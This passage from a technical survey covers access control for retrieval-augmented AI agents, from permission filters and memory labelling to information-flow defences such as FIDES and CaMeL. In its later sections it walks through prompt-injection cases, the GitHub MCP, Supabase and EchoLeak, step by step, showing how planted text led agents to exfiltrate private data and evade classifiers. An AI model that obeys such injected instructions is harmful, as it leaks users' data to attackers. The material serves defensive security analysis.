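The researchers also sent 90 probes containing prompt injections, such as attempts to impersonate another role or invoke a debugging mode. Without a filter, 80% of them retrieved another tenant's data when the agent's loop ran on the client and 62% when it ran on the server. With a filter, none did in either arrangement. The filter compared the user's identity with each document's ownership tag without using a model, so the injected text could not affect its decision. As in Hagverdiyev's replay experiment, a correctly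 enforced rule should allow no failures. The test used a mock login service that mapped each token to a tenant, and Arceo and Narsing assume that this mapping and the ownership tags are correct.

Filtering added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the authentication server took about 14 of these, finding the right document store took about 5, and evaluating the policy took less than one. Users are unlikely to notice the delay, since the model took 3 to 7 seconds to answer through a commercial API.

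Permission filters stopped every leak in the tests, whether they were called by the client or ran on the server, but someone who controls the client can skip the filter and call the unfiltered search directly. Moving the whole agent loop to the server prevents this, but in the tests it also added about 3 seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load. A company could instead keep the loop on the client, put the filter on the server, and offer clients no unfiltered search, because the leak occurs in the search.

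### Trading storage for speed

A company can avoid filtering during the search by building a separate index for each group of users. Each search then covers only permitted documents, but the company has to store a copy of every shared document in several indexes. Zhong and colleagues calculated the cost for simulated organisations with 1,000 users, 100 roles and a million passages from Wikipedia:

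| Simulated organisation | Average share a user may read | Storage with an index per role | Storage with an index per combination of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Random permissions, up to 3 roles | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× |
| Two layers of roles, up to 3 per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× |
| Two layers of roles, up to 9 per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× |

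Giving every combination of roles its own index took 408 times the storage of one shared index. That is hard to justify, because searches were only slightly faster than with one index per role.

Zhong and colleagues built HoneyBee to balance search speed against storage. It starts with one index for everyone and repeatedly splits the largest index by moving a role's documents into a new one. At each step it chooses the role whose move is expected to save the most search time per unit of extra storage, until it uses up its storage budget. When permissions followed the hierarchy, HoneyBee searched up to six times as fast as row-level security on a shared index, at the same recall of 0.95 and with only 1.4 times the storage. With random permissions, it was only 1.3 times as fast with 1.9 times the storage. Users who could read 28.5% of the documents gained little even from an index per role,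 because most searches of the shared index already found enough documents they could read.

HoneyBee keeps all of a role's documents together in one index, so roles that overlap only partly still force it to copy or mix documents. Han and colleagues divide the collection more finely. They first sort it into blocks, each containing the documents that exactly the same set of roles may read. If some documents are open to finance only, some to legal only and some to both, there are three blocks. An algorithm then combines the blocks into indexes in two ways:

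- It can copy the shared block into the finance index. This takes extra storage, but finance staff may read everything in the resulting index.
- It can merge the finance and legal blocks. This takes no extra storage, but every search of the merged index has to filter out documents that the user may not read.

If the user may read only a fraction *p* of the vectors in a merged index, the search has to consider 1/*p* times as many candidates. For example, if finance staff may read 2,000 of its 10,000 vectors, the search has to consider five times as many. To limit this, the system first searches the unmixed indexes, which contain only vectors the user may read, and records how close the fifth-best result is. It then probes each mixed index briefly and searches deeper only if that index could still contain a closer result.

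In tests with simulated roles on three datasets, the fuller version of this method was 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee when each query came from a single role. The researchers measured the competing system themselves, using 100 queries per workload. They also found that a single index with post-filtering is more efficient when a query covers roles that may read a large part of the collection, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

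Both systems rely on a company having a limited number of fairly stable roles. If employees share documents with each other one at a time, as in the OpenFGA model for Anne's folder, almost every document may have its own set of readers. Sorting documents by their readers would then produce thousands of tiny blocks. Such a company could still build indexes by department and check each candidate document for individual sharing permissions.

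### Letting a model judge access

All these filters need a record of who may read which document, but companies often have old files without reliable labels. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tests letting a language model decide what a user in a given role should see. The model is given a description of each role and judges whether someone in the user's role could reasonably ask the question. After another step generates an answer, the model judges whether the user may see it.

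The researchers had no realistic company data, so they used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each available only to certain character classes. For example, a wizard may ask about a fireball but not about a healing spell reserved for clerics. The system was supposed to block 261 of the 389 test questions.

The model-based system, using the best of four small open models, handled 85% of the questions correctly. An ordinary filter that compared the user's class with each spell's labels got 91%. The model-based system missed about 9% of the questions it should have blocked (roughly 24), and the ordinary filter missed about 2% (roughly 5). The reported precision implies that each system also blocked about a quarter of the permitted questions.

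The comparison probably understates how well an ordinary filter would protect private files. Some of its errors arose because the answering model's training data included the rules of Dungeons & Dragons, so the model could describe a spell whose text the filter had withheld. Training data is much less likely to include the contents of `layoffs-2027`. Other errors came from a similarity cut-off that excluded spells the user was allowed to read.

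The test questions weren't written to deceive the judging model either. That model reads the user's message, so an attacker could try to manipulate it through the message, which isn't possible with a comparison of labels. Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap may be unacceptable for classified or highly regulated documents, and didn't measure how long the extra model calls take.

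A model's mistakes do less harm if it can only remove documents. The retriever could apply the exact permission filter first and then let a model hold back passages that look sensitive, such as salaries in a file that someone shared too widely. An attacker who fools the model would get no more than the recorded permissions already allow. A model could also propose labels for old files, as long as a person approves them before the filter uses them.

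## What a retrieval filter leaves unprotected

A permission filter checks the user against a stored record of who may read each document, so an error in that record can let a forbidden passage through. The filter also has no effect on text that reaches the model by another route, such as an old conversation or a saved answer. It checks one reader and one document at a time, so it doesn't account for other people who may read the answer, or for several documents that may reveal more together than separately.

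### Wrong and outdated permissions

Suppose someone in payroll shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake. Hardly anyone noticed, because nobody knew where to look. Once the company indexes its files, an employee can ask the agent what her colleagues earn, and the spreadsheet comes up as the best match. The filter correctly lets it through, because she has permission to read it. An administrator can reduce this risk by not indexing sensitive files that are shared with everyone until their owners confirm that the sharing is intentional.

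Other files have no usable permissions, and a company may want a language model to write them. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an invented clinic with 24 people and 105 documents. Access was controlled by a gate that applies each document's label without using a model. With labels written by hand, the gate followed the clinic's policy for all 2,520 combinations of person and document. Six models, in seven configurations, then wrote the labels instead. They chose the right sensitivity category for 78% to 86% of documents, but the worst configuration reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23%. A document's contents often don't show who the clinic wants to read it.

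Some of those mismatches may be reasonable choices that another clinic would accept. But the models were also inconsistent, which is a problem no matter whose list is right. When a model labelled the same documents five times using the same request, between 13 and 124 of the access decisions changed. The researchers also tested 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The most accurate configuration got 87.8% right but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a rule that permitted everything would have scored 90.7%.

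Even a low error rate matters, because one question can match many restricted documents. Suppose a share *e* of them have labels that wrongly admit Anne, and that the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* matching documents gets through is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If *e* is 5% and *n* is 10, the chance is 40%.

Correct permissions can also go out of date. A database that filters during the search often uses a copy of the file service's permissions. If Ben removes Anne from a folder at 9 a.m. and the copy next updates at midnight, her agent can search the folder for another 15 hours. When removals happen at random times, the average delay is half the interval between updates.

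Budigi and Sirigiri measured a much shorter gap in their split design, where a document's vector changed an average of 3.54 milliseconds after its metadata. The gap grew under heavy writing. Their single PostgreSQL database has no gap because it makes both changes in one transaction. But if Ben changes the sharing settings in a separate file service, that database still has to receive the change. Checking permissions live for each candidate avoids the need to keep a copy of them. A company that does keep a copy can send changes to the index as they happen and regularly compare all the copied permissions with the originals, in case an update was lost.

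### Text that bypasses the retriever

On Monday, Anne's agent reads document 42. Ben stops sharing it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday Anne returns to the same conversation. The retriever would now drop the document, but its text is still in the conversation history, which the host sends to the model with each new question. To remove it, the host has to store the source of every retrieved passage, recheck permissions before each model call, and delete passages that fail. It also has to track which sources the agent's answers drew on. Deleting the text does little to keep it from Anne, who could have copied it on Monday, but it matters more if a colleague takes over the conversation.

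Saved answers can expose text that the user never had permission to read. Model calls are slow and cost money, so many applications reuse an answer when someone repeats a question or asks a similar one. Suppose a manager asks which teams will lose staff, and the answer draws on `layoffs-2027`. If Anne then asks the same question, the application may return the manager's answer without running the retriever. Keeping a separate cache for each user prevents this but makes reuse rare. The application can instead save a list of sources with each answer and reuse the answer only for someone who may read all of them.

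A saved summary causes a similar problem. If the manager's agent saves one in a folder that Anne can open, the index treats it as a new document with that folder's permissions.

Long-term memory makes the problem larger, because an agent may collect facts from conversations with many people over months. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, a September 2026 study by an independent researcher, proposes labelling each memory with its audience, meaning the people who were present when the agent recorded it. If *V* is the set of people in the current conversation and *A* is a memory's audience, the memory may enter the model's input only when

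*V* ⊆ *A*.

Suppose Anne owns an agent that also talks to her colleagues Ben and Carla. The rule counts Anne as present in every conversation, because the agent acts for her:

| Memory | Audience | Ben alone with the agent | Ben and Carla together | Someone unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The budget meeting is now on Friday (from a group chat) | Anne, Ben, Carla | Available | Available | Withheld |
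| Carla is applying for another job (from a private chat) | Anne, Carla | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| The office closes on public holidays | Everyone | Available | Available | Available |

Carla's job search stays out of the group conversation even though she is in it, because Ben would see the answer.

The agent also writes summaries that combine memories. It can write a separate summary for each audience, or limit a combined summary to people who can see every source. With the second option, only Anne and Carla could see a summary of the first two memories in the table. If the agent can't trace all the sources, it doesn't create the summary. Anne can share a memory with another group, but that permission doesn't extend to summaries made from it.

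The study tested the rule on 10,000 computer-generated histories, with two separately built memory stores. Neither put a forbidden memory into any of 200,000 model inputs. The rule guarantees that result, so it is more useful to know how many permitted memories the agent could still find. Filtered searches returned 97.2% of the relevant permitted memories in the top five results, compared with 74.0% when each session had a separate memory and 67.4% when all sessions shared one unfiltered memory. On one type of question, adding eight facts about other people lowered that share from 97.4% to 61.6% for unfiltered searches and did not change it for filtered ones.

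The study also tested whether filtering reduces answers about the wrong person. Unfiltered memory produced only 7 such answers out of 9,984 and the filtered stores produced none, too few to confirm the effect under the planned test. Other AI models judged many of the answers. The rule also depends on identifying participants correctly. If the system matches Ben's phone number to Carla, it will tell him about her job search.

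### When other people read the answer

Everyone in a shared channel can read an agent's answer, even if only one person asked the question. In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026) describes a chief financial officer (CFO) who connects an agent to a Slack channel with his own credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent retrieves executive salaries, which the CFO is allowed to see, and posts them to the whole channel. The example comes from a whitepaper that the OpenID Foundation announced in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025). The news site DIGIT reports the whitepaper's warning that current systems don't suit agents serving several people with different permissions in shared spaces.

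Using the analyst's permissions when the analyst asks would fix part of this. But if the finance chief asks in the channel, his permissions check passes and everyone there still sees the salaries.

Kolhe, who works on agent products at the identity company Okta, proposes that every reader must have permission. If *R* is the set of people in the channel and *D*(*r*) the documents that person *r* may read, the agent may search only

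⋂ *D*(*r*), taken over every *r* in *R*.

The host gets the list of members, works out which documents they can all read, and obtains credentials limited to those documents, so the salary files never leave their store.

The rule can make an agent much less useful. If ten people may each read 90% of the company's documents, and their permissions are independent, all ten may read only about 35% of the documents. For fifty such people, the share is about 0.5%. Colleagues' permissions usually overlap more than this, but the agent can never use more than the member with the least access may read. One outside contractor with access to three documents limits the agent to at most those three for everybody.

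An agent can stay somewhat useful by answering in a private message, where only the asker's permissions matter. It shouldn't say in the channel that it withheld a restricted file, since that would reveal that the file exists. Checking current members' permissions also doesn't stop people who join later from reading old answers. For sensitive subjects, the host would have to answer privately or hide earlier messages from new members.

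Kolhe compares the shared-channel problem to four vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce. In three of them, an attacker could use injected text to send data to an address the attacker controlled, and in the ServiceNow case an attacker could impersonate a user. The comparison is loose, because intersecting the channel members' permissions would not have stopped any of these attacks.

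### Conclusions from permitted documents

A filter also can't block a conclusion that the agent draws from documents the user is allowed to read. Suppose Anne is allowed to read an office lease that ends in March, a calendar entry called "Leeds handover" and a contract with an outside support firm. Together they suggest that the company will close its Leeds support office. Anne could work this out herself, but an agent can search thousands of documents for such connections in seconds.

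An administrator could restrict one of the three documents, but would first have to foresee the inference. A company could also have a model check questions or answers for confidential subjects, though such checks are unreliable. Liu and colleagues cite a confidentiality filter for company data whose recall fell to 74.35% when users didn't name the project they were asking about, as Anne wouldn't when asking about Leeds.

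### Links that lead to forbidden documents

Graph retrieval makes connections between documents explicit. A program extracts the people, companies and systems that each document mentions, and stores them as linked entities. A typical search then works as follows:

1. A vector search finds chunks that match the question, and the filter drops the forbidden ones.
2. The retriever follows links from the remaining chunks to the entities they mention.
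3. It follows further links to other chunks that mention the same entities.
4. It adds all of these chunks to the model's input.

If the filter runs only in step 1, a permitted chunk can lead to forbidden ones. An engineer's question about a server might retrieve a permitted manual that mentions a supplier, and the supplier's entry might link to another department's confidential incident report. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) compares this to the confused deputy, because the program that follows the links can reach the whole graph but acts for a user who can't.

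Thornton measured how often searches brought in at least one forbidden item, without any attacker:

| Collection | Vector search with a filter | With links followed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic company documents | 0% | 95% |
| 50,000 emails from Enron | 0% | 69.5% |
| 887 sections of US company filings | 0% | 8.5% |

Each search of the synthetic collection brought in roughly 16 to 19 forbidden items out of about 110, judging from the reported figures. Thornton had planted 15 entities that appeared in several departments' documents, so the 95% rate is partly a result of how the collection was built. The other two collections had no planted links, and the rate was lowest in the filings, where documents shared the fewest entities.

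Checking permissions again whenever the retriever reaches a new chunk reduced the leakage to zero in all three collections. This check doesn't cover entities, which have no owner because many documents mention them. The retriever also gives the model each entity's name, type and leading relationships. A relationship recording that a supplier will replace the support team could therefore reveal a secret even if the model never receives its source document. To prevent this, the program that builds the graph can record the source of every relationship, and the retriever can show each relationship only to people who may read its source.

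In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Wang found that graph RAG systems may leak less of the original text than ordinary RAG but are much more vulnerable to attacks that extract entities and their relationships. Leakage rose as the number of attack queries increased from 50 to 250.

The repeated check in Thornton's design relies on document labels too. Thornton reports no leakage with up to 5% of the labels wrong, whereas the survey by Liu and colleagues describes the same defence as still vulnerable when someone randomly corrupts 5% to 10% of them. A check that trusts its labels will let through a secret document wrongly marked as readable. Thornton's result may therefore mean that few of the wrong labels were of this kind, and it doesn't show that the check can detect them.

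### Questions that a database answers

Some questions have no document to filter. To find out how many open orders Acme Corp has, an agent writes a database query and reports the number that comes back. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, recommends three kinds of check outside the model:

- Whether the user may see this customer.
- Whether the user's role may use this type of data, such as orders or salaries.
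- Which fields, such as profit margins, the system must hide.

The system should apply the user's permissions before it runs the query and before the agent asks her which customer she meant. If the agent offers a choice between Acme Foods and Acme Defence, the user learns from the list alone that both are customers.

In a test with 21 questions and invented data, an agent that ran its queries directly broke the access policy seven times, while one with these authorization checks never did. Both were right on 90% of the questions they should have answered. Because the direct agent had no authorization checks, the test mainly shows that adding them didn't make the answers worse.

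Totals can still reveal individual values. Suppose Anne may see the total salary of any group of five or more people, but nobody's own salary. She asks for the total for her team of eight, and then for the seven members other than Ben. The difference is Ben's salary:

Ben's salary = total for eight − total for seven.

Each query satisfies the rules by itself. To prevent inferences from combined queries, the database has to consider earlier queries or add random noise to the totals. The noise makes answers to legitimate queries less exact.

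### Text recovered from vectors

A retrieval filter limits what searches return, but it doesn't protect the stored vectors from people who can get them without searching. A database administrator, a hosting company or someone with a stolen backup might have those vectors, and a trained model can often turn a chunk's vector back into an approximation of its text.

Liu and colleagues describe a defence that encrypts vectors while preserving the distances between them, so the database can still search. It reduced the overlap between recovered and original text from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale called BLEU. The encryption protects only the stored vectors, so the model can still reproduce any passage the retriever gives it.

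Deleting a document may not remove its vector either. Many indexes mark a vector as deleted but keep it until the next rebuild, because other searches pass through it. *Ghost Vectors*, a study cited in the survey, found that attackers could reconstruct text from these leftover vectors. Changing the encryption keys regularly lowered the attack's score on a measure of text overlap from 0.207 to zero. On clinical notes, however, the attack scored only 0.009 even without this defence, so a low score with it would have been little evidence that the defence worked. A company that must erase a document should rebuild the index or destroy the key, and treat copies of the vectors as copies of the text.

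### How far to trust the tests

Liu and colleagues had 32 people classify 118 studies of protection for RAG systems. Of these, 108 reported an improvement, but often under conditions that were easy for the defence. The attacker could ask only one question in 51 studies, and in only 11 could he ask several and adapt each one to the previous answers. Only 16 considered an authorised user, such as an employee or subscriber, who may search the collection but tries to extract more than she should. Anne is in that position in most of the cases above.

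The reviewers had some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109 studies, because researchers almost always tested their own defences against their own implementations of attacks. The reviewers had serious concerns about missing error margins or statistical tests in 72 studies. The most common test collections were general question-answering sets with little private material. Only 12 studies used the Enron emails, which do contain private text.

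*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared 64 studies of attacks with 56 of defences. Of the attacks, 31 aimed at questions the attacker couldn't know in advance or at extracting unknown records through repeated queries, but only 2 of the defences addressed such aims. The researchers used a language model for much of the screening, so the exact counts are less certain than the size of the gap.

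These weaknesses matter less for exact permission checks, which ignore the wording of the question, than for defences that try to recognise secrets in text. A low leakage rate for such a defence may mean only that the attacker gave up early. A company can test the defence by giving someone an ordinary employee's account and a list of facts that the account shouldn't reveal, then letting them ask as many follow-up questions as a curious employee would have time to ask.

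## Attacks that use only permitted actions

Suppose the hidden line in the stranger's file doesn't ask for a deletion. It tells the agent to open Anne's salary letter and email the text to an outside address. Anne may read the letter, and she often writes to people outside the company, so her token carries both `documents:read` and `mail:send`. The agent makes two calls:

| Call | Scope check | Object-level check |
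|---|---|---|
| `read_document(id=58)` | Passes | Passes, because Anne may view her own letter |
| `send_email(to=…, body=…)` | Passes | Passes, because Anne may send from her own account |

If the letter came from a search index, the permission filter would also let it through. Each check covers a single call, but the harm comes from the two calls together. The document service has no information about where the text will go, and the mail service has none about where it came from.

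### Three abilities in one agent

The developer who coined the term prompt injection, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent three abilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data to the attacker.

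A mail tool alone can supply all three because a mailbox holds private messages, accepts text from anyone and can send replies. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook. Willison points out that an agent can pass data to an attacker by loading an image or showing the user a link whose web address contains the stolen text. MCP adds to the risk by encouraging users to combine tools from different makers. A vendor can block a way of sending data out in its own product, but not in a user's combination of tools.

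An attacker who wants to steal data this way needs all three, so removing any one of them prevents the theft even if the model follows every injected instruction. Destroying data doesn't require a way to contact the outside, so an agent without one can still delete document 42 if it reads the stranger's file and has permission to delete.

Some vendors say their filters catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in web security. At that rate, an attacker who sends twenty differently worded emails has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent.

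### Four cases from 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates such a theft with GitHub's official MCP server, which connects an agent to a user's code repositories. The user had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories, and copied what it found into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leak included the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

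Claude Desktop, the host in this test, asks users by default to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow". It also says GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server, because the server's code works as intended. A token limited to the public repository would still have prevented this theft, and it would have been enough for the user's request, which concerned only that repository.

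Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, reports a similar demonstration by General Analysis, a security company. Supabase provides databases for app developers. An attacker submits a support ticket with instructions in it, and a developer later asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor connects to the database through `service_role`, a role that row-level security doesn't restrict. It follows the ticket's instructions and copies private data from the database into a text field that the attacker can see.

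According to *When AI Has Root*, an analysis by the security vendor Pomerium, the company's support staff had a database role that let them read and answer tickets but gave them no rights to the sensitive tables. The agent's task required only the tickets. If the agent had connected with the support staff's role, the database would have refused the query for private data.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that MCP bypasses row-level security, but concedes that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The security rules still applied to other roles, but they didn't cover the agent's role and so didn't protect against it. Supabase reports no cases of customers losing data this way. It had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers, and says these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

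Supabase now recommends read-only mode by default, which runs queries as a database user that can't change anything. That would have blocked this attack, because the agent had to write to the ticket before the attacker could see the data. But if the agent had also had a mail tool, it could have emailed the data instead.

The third case, known as EchoLeak, needed no permission to send anything. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs extracted data from it with one email:

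1. The attacker emails an employee from outside the company. The instructions seem to address the employee, so Microsoft's injection classifier doesn't flag them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. The email covers many topics, which makes it likely that the retriever will pick up a part of it along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer, with private data in the image's address. Microsoft's filter for outside links misses the image because of the way the model writes the address.
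4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. It may load images only from listed domains, but one of them belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request. The service passes the data to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to click anything. The attack could expose any text in the model's input, including the chat history and retrieved files. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and the vulnerability has since been patched. Ravia writes that, as far as the researchers know, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. The browser that displayed the answer sent the data out, so the agent never made a request to send it that a service could have refused.

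Thieves used stolen OAuth tokens, without any injected text, to take data from users of Salesloft's Drift, an AI chatbot that companies link to their customer databases. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to clients, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to other applications. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export records, including those of support cases, customer accounts and users, from companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that would let them into more systems.

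Larsen told the news site CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (Enterprise Security Tech, *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*). On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. The thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They couldn't reach a company's other mailboxes, because each token worked only for an account linked to Drift.

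Larsen and colleagues don't list the scopes on the Salesforce tokens, so it is unclear how much of the exported data Drift needed. The thieves could not have used sender-constrained tokens without also stealing the matching keys.

The table shows whether each of the three controls would have stopped the attack. Here, "object-level check" means checking the permissions of the user or account whose authority the agent used.

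| Case | Permissions held | What was lost | Narrower scopes | Object-level check | Filtered retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | Read private repositories, write to the public one | Private projects, salary and moving plans, in a demonstration | Yes, with a token for the public repository only | No, the user owned all the repositories | No, the user may read them |
| Supabase MCP server | Read and write every table | Private data, in a demonstration | Yes, read-only access would have closed this exit | Yes, if the agent used the support role | Only if it applied the support role's limits |
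| EchoLeak | Read the employee's mail, files and chats | No known customer data, but anything in the model's input was at risk | No, though less access would have exposed less | No, the employee may read all of it | No, the employee may read both the email and the files |
| Salesloft Drift | Query customers' Salesforce records, and read some linked mailboxes | Business records and credentials, with over 700 organisations potentially affected | No, but they could have reduced the loss | Only for records that Drift's account couldn't read | No, the thieves queried Salesforce directly |

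Narrower permissions would have helped with the GitHub and Supabase agents, which could have done their jobs with much less access. Copilot is harder to restrict because people use it to search all their mail and files. A filter could keep outside emails away from Copilot, but it would have to consider who wrote a text as well as who may read it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) proposes access control based on a text's origin, among other remedies.

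### Separating reading from sending

A host can avoid giving all three abilities to the same session. Anne's assistant could summarise the folder in a session that can't send anything out, and she could then start a second session to email the result. Splitting the scopes between two tokens wouldn't be enough if one model can direct calls with both, because it could read the letter with the first and send it with the second.

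Text passed between the sessions can also carry the injection. If the summary still contains the stranger's line and the second model reads it, that model might attach private files from Anne's mailbox. The host can prevent this by having ordinary code attach the summary to an email that Anne addresses herself.

Invariant Labs recommends a rule, enforced by a product it sells, that limits an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has used a repository, the rule blocks calls to any other. This would have stopped the GitHub attack when the agent tried to open a private repository, but it would also block legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one project to another.

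Supabase recommends giving agents development databases or anonymised copies instead of live customer data. This removes the private data and suits a developer building an app, but not a support agent, who has to work with real tickets.

### Limiting destinations

Another option is to let the agent read anything but restrict where it can send data. A company could allow email only to its own staff, or let the browser load images only from approved domains. RAR and PAuth can fix the recipient of a particular call. A list of allowed destinations works for a whole session without a prompt for each message, but the agent can't write to anyone who isn't on the list.

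The cases show that a list of approved domain names is a weak limit. Microsoft had such a list, and the attack relayed the data through a service on it. In the other two demonstrations, the data never had to leave an approved service. The GitHub agent wrote to the user's own public repository, and the Supabase agent wrote to a ticket in the same database. Both places were unsafe because an attacker could read them.

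A better rule extends the one for shared audiences to outgoing messages. The host should send a message only if everyone who can read the destination may also read every document the message draws on. This rule would have blocked the write in the GitHub case, where anyone on the internet could read the destination but only the user was entitled to the private data. To apply the rule, the host has to record which documents each message draws on, because it can't identify them from reworded text.

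### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control keeps that record by labeling data and carrying the labels along as a program uses the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a Microsoft research system. One label records whether data comes from a trusted source, and another can list the people who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result.

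A policy engine written in ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) summarises the policy in two rules. An agent may not take a consequential action while its input contains untrusted content, and it may not disclose confidential data to an unauthorised destination. After Anne's agent reads the stranger's file, the first rule blocks the email with her salary letter. It would also stop the agent from deleting document 42, which the scope and ownership checks allow in case C.

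The first rule would make the agent nearly useless if it applied to every file the agent reads. Anne couldn't have the agent forward the stranger's file to her manager, because it couldn't send anything after reading the file. FIDES avoids this by storing the text in a variable, such as `file_1`, and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can then write a call that sends `file_1` to the manager. The model has still seen only trusted input, so the call can go ahead if the manager is allowed to read the file.

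When the agent needs a fact from the hidden text, FIDES can pass the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A malicious file can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction. This approach doesn't work when the agent has to take its instructions from the text, as when a user asks it to complete today's items on her to-do list.

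Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* (2024), which contains 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack. With enforcement on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks off, FIDES let attacks through, and hiding and revealing data lowered task completion by 6.3%. That drop comes from the added complexity and doesn't include tasks that the policies block.

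A blocked call doesn't have to end the task, because the host can ask the user to approve it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents with information-flow control needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human approvals than a basic agent without it, while completing the same share of tasks. A planner called Prudentia, which accounts for the policy when choosing its steps, needed fewer approvals than FIDES. To reduce interruptions, the system in *APPA* (2026) responds to a refusal by automatically looking for a way to continue that the registered policies permit.

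Newer tests are less favourable. *A2M* (September 2026) reported success rates of 11.1% to 22.9% for three kinds of attack on GLM-4.6 with a defence modelled on FIDES, not FIDES itself. A label-based defence can fail if someone labels a source wrongly or leaves an action out of the policy. Tracking also takes time, and the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the delay limits its use in agents that must respond quickly.

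### A plan fixed before reading

CaMeL, a system from 2025 that Supabase recommends to companies running their own models, fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes the plan, while a quarantined model processes untrusted data and has no tools. For Anne's summary, the plan might be this program:

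```python
files = list_folder("reports")
texts = [read_document(f) for f in files]
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these files", texts)
save_document("Summary", summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and keeps the results in variables that the privileged model never reads. The stranger's line reaches only the quarantined model, where it may spoil the summary but can't add a deletion or an email to a program that contains neither.

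An attacker can still alter the data that a legitimate plan uses, such as an email address taken from a contacts file. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. A policy could block the agent from sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. Untrusted data can also determine which of the plan's existing branches runs.

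Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) published the latest measurements in October, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They found that when a lead agent delegates to specialised sub-agents, protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't always protect the whole system. In one test, a database agent could only run queries and a notification agent could only send messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email a copy to an outside address.

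The database agent and the lead agent kept to their original plans. But the lead agent included the summary in its instruction to the notification agent, which treated the whole text as a trusted request and wrote a new plan that included the outside email. Assigning reading and sending to different agents did not prevent the leak, because the injected text could still pass from one to the other.

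The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each sub-agent its instructions and its data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the sub-agent's planning model never sees the data. They tested it on a version of *AgentDojo* that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. These were the shares of attacks that succeeded:

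| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

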